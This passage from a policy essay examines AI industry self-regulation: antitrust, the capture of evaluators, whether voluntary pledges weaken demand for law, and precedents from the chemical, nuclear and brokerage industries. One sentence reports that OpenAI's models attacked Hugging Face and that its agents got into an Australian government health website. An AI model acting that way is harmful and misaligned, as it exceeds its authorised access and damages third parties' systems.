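The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have given developers little antitrust guidance. In December 2024, at the end of the Biden administration, they withdrew the guidelines that told competitors which kinds of collaboration were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to AI Central, a newsletter, the agencies began an inquiry into replacements in February 2026. The comment period ended in May, and by July they had issued nothing new. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, blamed his predecessors for leaving "millions of businesses in the dark".

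Mills (2026) writes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that in July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for laboratories that share information about threats. The exemption would help with warnings about an attack but, as Mills describes it, would not cover a joint slowdown.

Critics think the developers don't need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks without it. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, reached a milder conclusion about the coalition that Anthropic formed to search important software for weaknesses with its Mythos model, which only members can use. The article warns that the coalition must not become a front for an illegal cartel,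 and says existing legal tools let companies cooperate under oversight.

On 18 September, without waiting for the agencies to act, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had colluded to slow AI down. *Big AI*, an opinion article in OpEdNews, reports the suit and finds the case fairly strong, though it so far consists of allegations.

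### When testers depend on the companies they test

Capture can also be indirect. If a law relies on private auditors, companies that influence the auditors don't need to influence the regulator. Wei and colleagues call this private regulator capture.

Developers control access to their models, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited to test the next release. Thorough tests of a large model also require expensive computing power, and a small nonprofit may have to use the developer's own machines or credits. The developer can then limit how much testing takes place without hiding anything.

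People also move between testing bodies and developers. Few people specialize in testing frontier models, and developers can pay them more than nonprofits or governments do. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that auditors were already open to milder influence because they speak at the same conferences as the companies' staff.

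Fees are the most visible way an evaluator can depend on AI companies, but some ties are indirect. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine cites no finding that this tie affected, and the METR investigation it mentions was about OpenAI. Legislators writing a conflict-of-interest law would still have to decide whether such a tie must be disclosed or should disqualify the evaluator.

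The best evidence on how fees affect auditors' findings comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The checks might work less well for AI, because a smokestack reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model is deceiving its testers. But the method of payment would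 be easy to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could choose the evaluator.

The White House accord has each company pick its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Another remedy, proposed in some bills, is for government to license independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Government could revoke the licence of an assessor that passed everybody, which would make leniency risky as long as somebody checked the assessor's work. But occupational licensing was one of the main examples in Stigler's article of a rule that protects the people already in a trade. If the first licensed assessors helped to write the requirements, they could keep out stricter newcomers.

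Conflict-of-interest rules cover staff and side business. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audited and made the partner in charge change every five years. An AI law could likewise stop an evaluator from selling advice to a developer it tests, and make its senior staff wait before joining one. Such rules are harder to apply in a field with so few specialists, and a two-year wait might deter good people from becoming evaluators. Wei and colleagues see the same trade-off for government officials, and therefore put more weight on independent funding and on building expertise outside the companies.

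In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that cooperation between a regulator and a company often works better than constant punishment, but that the conditions that allow cooperation also allow capture. They therefore proposed giving a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. The company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Because it might succeed, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the seat and expose a holder that had become too lenient.

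A seat on an AI safety body would be worth little to a public-interest group without access to test results and the right to sue. A group that can't see the results has to trust what developers report, and one that can't sue can only resign in protest. Its membership might even make the body look more credible, which is the cooptation that Selznick described. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source developers on his board, but those developers are part of the industry. The founding companies could offer public-interest groups a seat and full access to test results themselves, but the right to enforce a safety rule in court against a developer that never joined would have to come from a legislature.

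## Whether voluntary programmes weaken the demand for law

A public-interest group without a useful seat on an industry body can still campaign for a statute, but whether it does depends partly on how much its supporters think companies are already doing. The three positions imply different changes in support for a law when companies announce a voluntary programme. If industry bodies block reform, support should fall. If they make a law easier to pass, support should hold steady or rise, because people have seen that the practice is possible. If they lead to a law on the developers' terms, support should fall for strict laws and rise for laws that require what companies already do.

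Economists have worked out when a voluntary programme should, in theory, end a campaign for law. Researchers have also tested the idea on voters, activists and officials, but they mostly asked about plastic, eggs and bees rather than AI.

### A programme just good enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat politics as a market that citizens can enter by organising. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise, which requires them to inform themselves, raise money and pay lobbyists. If they organise, they and the companies press the government in opposite directions, and it sets a rule. If they don't, they get only the voluntary restraint. Companies that foresee this will offer just enough restraint that citizens don't find organising worthwhile.

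In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies deter citizens from pushing for regulation by treating them better than they otherwise would, whereas an established business usually deters rivals by making entry to its market look unprofitable. This means that forestalling regulation can leave everyone better off under conditions the paper sets out, especially as neither side spends money on a political fight.

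A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a safety law is worth 100 to citizens. A campaign for it succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. Companies offer a voluntary programme worth *v*, which citizens keep if the campaign fails. Winning would then gain them only 100 − *v*, so a campaign pays only if

*p*(100 − *v*) > *c*

If a campaign for a law costs 20 and has a 0.5 chance of success, the campaign stops being worthwhile once the voluntary programme is worth 60. If the campaign costs 40, a programme worth 20 is enough to deter it, so a weaker programme can forestall a law that is harder to pass.

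| Cost of campaign | Value of campaigning with no programme | Programme that forestalls the law | Citizens' gain or loss if the programme is real | Gain or loss if it delivers only 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 60 | +30 | −15 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | +10 | +5 |

Citizens gain in both cases if the programme delivers what it promises and lasts. It gives them 60, while the cheaper campaign was worth 30 on average (half of 100, minus the cost of 20). But if they expect 60 and receive 15, they have given up a campaign worth twice what they got. The same happens if the programme is worth 60 but companies abandon it after a quarter of the time a law would have lasted. Citizens with the expensive campaign have less to lose, because even 15 is more than the 10 they could expect from campaigning.

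The example assumes that companies keep the programme going if a campaign fails. If they instead threaten to cancel it as soon as anyone campaigns, citizens have to choose between the programme and a campaign worth 30. A programme worth 30 is then enough to stop them from campaigning, which is half of what companies needed to offer before. Members of a voluntary body can make this threat because they are free to leave it.

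If a campaign in this example costs 20 and has only a one-in-ten chance of success, it loses money even without a programme, so companies don't need to offer anything. Anyone who thinks Congress was never going to pass a law in 2026 therefore can't use this model to explain why six companies signed the White House accord. The companies may have been worried about the states, the courts, their customers or the next Congress, or they may have wanted to please the president.

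By the same arithmetic, a voluntary programme can discourage campaigns for structural reform but not for disclosure duties. Suppose citizens could campaign for a licensing law worth 100 at a cost of 40, or for a disclosure law worth 50 at a cost of 10, each with an even chance of success. A voluntary programme worth 25 makes the licensing campaign not worthwhile, since half of the remaining 75 is 37.5. The disclosure campaign is still worthwhile, because half of the remaining 25 is 12.5, which exceeds its cost of 10. If the disclosure law passes, licensing would add only another 50, and half of that is well below the cost of 40. Other numbers would give other results, but the pattern appears whenever the stricter law is hard enough to pass. This is one way a modest industry programme could end campaigns for release approval without preventing a law like SB 53.

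Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence that companies behave as the model predicts. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. This is good evidence that companies respond to political pressure. It does not show the step that matters most here, that people then stopped asking for laws because factories were cleaner.

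### Activists, officials and delay

Citizens can also pressure a company directly, for example through a boycott. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model boycotts, self-regulation and public regulation together over time. Both the regulator and the company have a reason to wait, because the regulator would rather avoid the administrative cost of a rule if the company is about to restrain itself, and the company would rather avoid the cost of restraint if the regulator is never going to act. They conclude that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

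The White House asked Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before it went further, which fits this account fairly well. An industry agreement would save the government some work, and that was enough reason for officials to make the request even if the companies had neither fooled nor captured them.

The model also predicts that the effect of direct pressure on companies depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which benefits activists and leaves companies worse off. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to head off a rule, and they gain while activists lose.

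AI developers are subject to both Congress, which has passed no law on frontier AI, and California, which passes such laws. Because Congress has not acted, activists in Washington may make a real gain by getting developers to promise outside audits. In California, the same promise might take the place of something stronger. An advocacy group deciding whether to welcome a pledge should perhaps consider where it expects the next law to come from.

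Egorov and Harstad say their model is consistent with the United States having more activism and self-regulation and Europe having more public regulation. AI policy has followed the same pattern, with a voluntary accord in the United States and legislation in the European Union. But Europe also regulates chemicals and food additives more than the United States does, for reasons that have little to do with boycotts.

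Other economists have found reasons why voluntary programmes could produce more regulation, and Dana and Nadler (2019) mention two in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Some companies may adopt stricter and more costly measures than the law requires in the hope of triggering a tough rule that hurts their rivals, much as Salop and Scheffman's work suggests. A company can also bring a rule on itself by accident, because officials who see that it can afford to be clean may demand more of it than of a company that seems to be struggling. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether a programme will reduce demand for law, and the experiments are a better guide.

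### Recycled plastic and cage-free eggs

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the best-known experiments, which studied three groups that often demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird conservation society, helped the researchers reach the activists. The survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, which polls local government, so its participants were probably more like town councillors than senators.

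The researchers asked people how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In a deep programme, for example, companies promised containers with 70 per cent recycled content, and in a shallow one only 30 per cent. The programmes also varied in breadth, with either every company in the industry or only half of them agreeing to take part.

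Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the strict rules. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) estimated the size of the effect with simulations in which supporters and opponents of regulation compete. Supporters won in 68 per cent of cases when there was no voluntary programme. When every company joined a programme, this fell to 4 per cent if the programme was deep and 16 per cent if it was shallow. Most of the reduction therefore came from getting every company to join, rather than from what the companies promised to do. Programmes that only half the industry joined made a slight difference. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

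These percentages describe who wins, and they can change much more than opinion does. If six members of an eleven-member council support a ban and one changes her mind, support falls by only nine percentage points, but the ban goes from passing to failing. The simulations may be right about close contests and still make a voluntary programme seem to persuade more people than it does.

The research is less clear than some accounts suggest about how many companies must join a voluntary programme for it to weaken the demand for law. Malhotra and colleagues wrote in a 2017 working paper that the effect appeared "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". The abstract of the published version says it was strongest when all of them joined. Under the later wording, a programme with obvious gaps in membership could still relieve some of the pressure on an industry.

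One of Malhotra's examples shows how a narrow programme can fail. Juul, an e-cigarette company, had stopped selling sweet and fruity flavours in shops, and Malhotra suggested that it was trying to prevent a wider ban. In January 2020, less than a year after he wrote, the Food and Drug Administration announced a crackdown on cartridges in every flavour except tobacco and menthol. Juul had acted alone, at a time when parents and politicians were alarmed about teenage vaping. Another of his examples is the set of trading halts that FINRA introduced to prevent crashes caused by high-speed trading, which he thought might head off a tax or a ban. FINRA covers its whole industry, and Congress has passed neither a tax nor a ban, though lobbying by the financial industry contributed to that.

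In two studies, Dana and Nadler tested how companies' adoption of politically contested practices, such as selling cage-free eggs or using wood from sustainable forests, affects support for laws that would make those practices compulsory. A company's announcement might reduce support by making people think the market had solved the problem, or increase it by making them notice the problem for the first time. Dana and Nadler found that an announcement can increase support, though the effect depended on people's politics. They suggested that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a proposal to the public.

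Something like this happened outside the laboratory with eggs. McDonald's promised in 2015 to move to cage-free eggs, and Walmart did the same in 2016. Voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 then approved laws against selling eggs from hens kept in small cages. The promises may have helped the laws pass by making them look affordable. But animal-welfare groups had campaigned for both the promises and the laws, so their campaigns could explain both.

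The two experiments can be reconciled because they mostly tested support for different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about a law that went far beyond the voluntary programme, such as a complete ban on a kind of packaging when companies had offered to recycle more of it. Dana and Nadler asked about a law requiring what the companies were already doing. A company's promise could easily make a person more supportive of a law that matches it and less supportive of a stricter one. The number of companies taking part also matters. If one supermarket sells only cage-free eggs, a law would extend the practice to all the others, but if they all do, a law would achieve little.

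If the same is true of AI, the White House accord would increase support for compulsory outside audits and reduce support for government approval before release. Critics predict something similar when they say that law will come on the leading developers' terms. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of law, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

### A larger test

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, examined this question in two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the American population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to find a pattern in the results and then claim to have expected it.

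In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to cut plastic waste and others did not. The researchers also told some participants that Coca-Cola supported a bill to make buyers pay a refundable deposit on each plastic bottle, told some that it opposed the bill, and told the rest nothing about its position. They could do this honestly because the company has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no detectable effect on support for the bill. They made the company seem more moral and more credible, but no better at persuading people to support or oppose the bill.

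The researchers designed the next experiment to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Some participants read real material about Walmart's efforts, along with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Support for regulation was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who read about Walmart than among those who did not. When the researchers compared the same people before and after, support rose by about 5 points.

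Answers to further questions suggest that the change was so small because Walmart's efforts had both of the effects earlier researchers had argued about, and the two largely cancelled out. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to fight a law, and this belief was associated with more support for one. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support.

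Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test with a programme that the whole industry had joined. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points, and even that drop was close to what chance could produce. This seriously weakens the claim that a universal pledge reliably reduces public demand for regulation. One replication on one issue does not refute the original study, but the effect is probably small, since it almost disappeared in the case where it had been largest.

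*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), a study in Switzerland, reached a conclusion closer to Malhotra's. It used a national referendum on whether Swiss companies should be liable for harm they cause abroad. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because most cantons voted against it. A weaker law took effect instead, mainly requiring reporting and checks on child labour and conflict minerals. In a referendum that close, an effect of two points can matter.

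The public is also only one of the groups Malhotra and colleagues studied. Kim and colleagues didn't test officials or activists, and they say their results offer little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help companies that lobby regulators directly, or lead campaigners to put pressure on companies instead of legislatures. Those routes matter most for AI safety bodies, because congressional staff who deal with AI have heard of the Frontier Model Forum, while few voters have, and it can't reassure people who don't know about it.

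None of these experiments concerned AI, and people may react differently to promises about it. Most people already know about plastic pollution, but a developer that promises to test whether its model can help make a biological weapon may be telling them about that danger for the first time. The promise might therefore make them more worried and more interested in a law. Kim and colleagues list changing how serious a problem seems as one way a voluntary effort can affect opinion.

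An experiment on support for AI regulation would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could describe the White House accord to some people and not to others, vary how many developers had signed it, and ask separately whether people support compulsory audits and government approval before release. If support for audits rose while support for approval fell, the accord would be having the effect its critics fear, even if total support for regulation stayed the same. Asking legislative staff the same questions would be even more useful, though they are harder to recruit.

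### How much of the industry has joined

Malhotra's participants read that either all or half of an industry had joined. There is no such exact figure for AI, because the share depends on which companies count as frontier developers. One reasonable list has twelve: seven American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI), four Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu) and one French (Mistral). Leaving out Amazon or adding another Chinese company would change the totals slightly.

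| Arrangement | American developers (of 7) | Chinese developers (of 4) | Mistral | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 7 | 1 | Yes | 9 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 0 | No | 6 |
| White House accord, 2026 | 5 | 0 | No | 5 |
| Standards Authority, as planned | 3 | 0 | No | 3 |

The two arrangements from 2026 include fewer of the twelve developers than the two older ones. Only three of the twelve are planning the Standards Authority. The White House accord has six signatories, one of which is the chipmaker Nvidia. The Seoul commitments come closest to covering the industry, but they let each company write its own framework.

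Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral are outside the Forum, the accord and the planned Authority. All five have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhipu and Mistral did sign the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 a group of Chinese companies that included DeepSeek and Alibaba signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. But no single arrangement covers nearly all American and Chinese developers.

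A testing body can evaluate and report on a developer that never joined it if the developer's models are available to download, but it can't make that developer change anything. CAISI, the American government's testing office, evaluated DeepSeek's models this way in 2025, without an agreement with the company.

On a strict reading of the experiments, AI's voluntary bodies are too narrow to forestall much regulation. One reason for caution is that people respond to how broad a programme seems. The makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta's assistant all signed the accord, so it may seem very broad to someone who has heard of those products. Headlines about top technology companies agreeing to police themselves don't mention companies that didn't sign, such as Moonshot. Activists and congressional staff are more likely to notice who is missing.

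The AI companies missing from the voluntary programmes also weaken the case for a law, because an American statute would have trouble reaching them. Congress could stop a Chinese developer from selling access to its model in the United States, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. In the experiments on plastic, a law was the obvious way to deal with companies that stayed out of the voluntary programme, but opponents of AI regulation cite such companies as a reason not to pass one, saying that strict rules would only help China.

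Malhotra's results also suggest that an industry that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would recruit as many companies as possible, even if that meant requiring less of them. The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed joint standards, but it required little of them. The Standards Authority would require more of its members and has attracted fewer. If the experiments are a good guide, the accord is more likely than the Authority to reduce demand for a law, though critics have focused much of their effort on the Authority. The companies need not have planned this, since agreements that need everyone's signature tend to end up weak.

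### What voters said

The voluntary arrangements grew between 2023 and the autumn of 2026, but opinion polls show no sign that they satisfied the public. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, published the following April, 58 per cent of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, while 21 per cent had the opposite worry. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. By September 2026, when the Forum was three years old, 64 per cent of respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

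These polls asked different questions, so the differences between their figures don't show a trend. People who think AI is developing too fast also don't necessarily want a law. A person may want both slower development and less government, and Pew's finding that most Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively suggests that quite a few do. This distrust may be a better opportunity for an industry body than complacency is, because someone who doubts the government could accept private auditors as the least bad choice without believing that the companies have solved anything.

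The White House accord had not ended public concern about AI by the midterm elections on 3 November, five weeks later. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

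The exit poll is weaker evidence about safety regulation than it looks. The briefing doesn't name the pollster, and the question combined AI with data centres, which house the computers that train and run the models. The 56 per cent would therefore include people who voted because of their electricity bills as well as people who fear a rogue model. It would also include voters who wanted fewer rules, since respondents were asked how much the subject mattered, not what Congress should do about it. Concerns about data centres and AI safety do overlap for some people. Crowell & Moring mention William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan who built his candidacy around opposition to data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

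The results still point to a gap in what the industry has offered. No safety consortium addresses electricity prices, water or noise. In terms of the worked example, the accord's value to a voter who is angry about a data centre is therefore close to zero, and a campaign is as attractive to her as before. Ballot measures also let voters decide for themselves, which leaves officials less room to argue that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

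Steady or rising concern doesn't prove that the voluntary bodies had no effect. During the same months, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and its agents got into an Australian government health website. News like that would probably increase demand for a law, perhaps by much more than the few points the experiments measured. If the accord reduced support for regulation by two points while the incidents raised it by ten, the polls would show a rise of eight. Still, any calming effect on the public in 2026 was too small to outweigh the news.

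The size of the effect on activists and officials is less clear, and the election has changed the conditions for both. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier AI legislation and see some bipartisan interest, but warn that divided government makes the results uncertain. In the worked example, a programme worth 20 can forestall a campaign that costs 20 and has a one-in-four chance of success. If the chance rises to one in two, the programme has to be worth 60. Developers that want to avoid a statute would therefore have to offer the new Congress considerably more than they offered in September. The Standards Authority would arrive at about the right time to serve as such an offer, but the three companies began planning it before anyone knew who would win.

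## Whether industry bodies restrain their members

A larger offer to the new Congress would benefit the public only if the developers kept it. If a joint body held its members to good safety practice as firmly as a statute would, the public would lose little by having the body instead of the statute. Chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers set up such bodies after disasters, and researchers and regulators have had decades to check how the members behaved.

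### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so a careless company's accident also hurt careful ones. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, writes that such codes appear in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

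The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste, for example, but not by any set amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

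King and Lenox tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, the Environmental Protection Agency's register, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme did. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure.

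Members were dirtier than similar companies that had not joined. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members by about 0.045 standard deviations a year, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Over six years, that would add up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

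The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, to control for lasting differences between companies. This comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement and may have slowed it.

They also compared the years before and after the programme began. The annual fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. For individual plants rather than companies, the figures were 13 and 6 points. Over the whole period the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could therefore have truthfully pointed to great progress under Responsible Care, even though its members were not responsible for the acceleration.

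King and Lenox suggest that membership helped companies hide bad records, because they could say they followed accepted practice and outsiders found it harder to tell good members from bad ones. They acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, covered a longer period and tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants but were much less likely to have accidents. An explosion damages the company's own plant and the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The programme seems to have worked where members already had a strong reason of their own to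 improve.

Responsible Care did not stop Congress from legislating on pollution. The 1986 law that created the inventory came before the programme, but the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which added duties to prevent chemical accidents, came a year after it. Legislation on plant security did stall. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Jon Corzine proposed that the government set and enforce security rules for chemical plants, and a Senate committee approved his bill unanimously in July 2002. The association opposed the bill and imposed its own security code. The bill died, and in 2006 Congress passed a weaker law that did not let the government reject a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure. Critics of AI self-regulation fear the same sequence, though lobbying could have killed the bill without the code.

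The programme became stricter. By October 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system, and third parties had to verify the security measures, according to the industry's reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. That research depended on emissions data that companies published only because a statute required it.

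### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened the future of every company that owned a reactor. Later that year, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal (2010) says they acted on the recommendation of President Carter's commission of inquiry, while Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* says they incorporated INPO before the commission's final report.

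A team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspects and rates each plant roughly every two years. The outside engineers know from experience where operators cut corners. Companies help develop the standards, but INPO makes the decision, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but its president showed chief executives one another's ratings at a yearly meeting, according to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The head of a badly run plant therefore had to face his peers.

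If embarrassment does not work, INPO can go to the company's board and press for new management or a shutdown. A poor rating also affects the plant's insurance premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO far more competent than the government's inspectors, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

American law also gives each nuclear company a direct financial reason to care how the others train their reactor operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every nuclear company in the country must contribute. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. The industry also feared that another serious accident would close plants everywhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, says in its material on INPO that the action of any one utility affects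 all of them.

The results look good. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had less than one. Reactors' output also rose from under 60 per cent of their potential to around 90 per cent by the early 2000s. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009 that radiation from a commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. That claim is weaker evidence of INPO's effect, because about 20 of those years came before INPO existed.

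INPO wasn't the only reason for the improvement. The NRC imposed many new requirements after the accident and kept inspectors permanently at each plant, and companies earned more from reactors that didn't break down. No group of similar American reactors stayed outside INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what he meant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more influence once the government had closed the plant and could keep it closed.

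INPO also delayed at least one binding rule. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant workers. INPO had its own programme for approving training, so the NRC endorsed it in a policy statement instead of writing a rule. Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had asked for binding requirements. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 but let plants meet it through INPO's approval. The rule was based on industry practice, as supporters of AI safety bodies hope AI law will be, but it took 11 years and a lawsuit.

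In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in their inspections.

In 2010, the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said an oil industry version would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. The commission also warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, should not run it, but the industry put its new safety centre inside the institute. INPO had been separate from the nuclear industry's lobby from the start, which made it easier for a company to believe that a bad rating was about safety.

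### Stockbrokers from the Maloney Act to FINRA

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and put the stock exchanges under its supervision. Thousands of dealers who traded outside the exchanges remained hard to police. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations to write and enforce rules for their members, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the SEC the next year. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door in the hope of never using it.

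Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act let members refuse non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, so firms that stayed out had trouble making money. In 1975 Congress required the NASD to get SEC approval before most rule changes and let the SEC rewrite the NASD's rules. In 1983 it ended firms' option to register directly with the SEC instead of joining. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm to become FINRA.

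Thomas describes FINRA as having real power over its 3,000 or so member firms. It can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar a broker from the business for life. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, and most of its directors must be independent of the industry. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts. In 2024 an appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm, its harshest penalty, before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

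The NASD's worst recorded failure came in Nasdaq, the market it ran. In 1994, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths when quoting 70 of the 100 most active stocks. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price, which was the dealers' profit, at 25 cents or more. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several large stocks began using odd eighths. An SEC investigation concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

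Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, while his brokerage belonged to the NASD and then FINRA. After the scheme collapsed in December 2008, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. The SEC, a government agency, had also failed to uncover the fraud despite receiving detailed complaints about Madoff for years, so the case counts against government oversight as well as self-regulation.

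Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public disciplinary records to measure how well it ordinarily performs. About 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. So misconduct is punished, but fairly leniently. The study can't show whether a government agency would have been stricter. It was possible only because FINRA publishes its disciplinary records, whereas neither INPO nor any AI body publishes its members' results.

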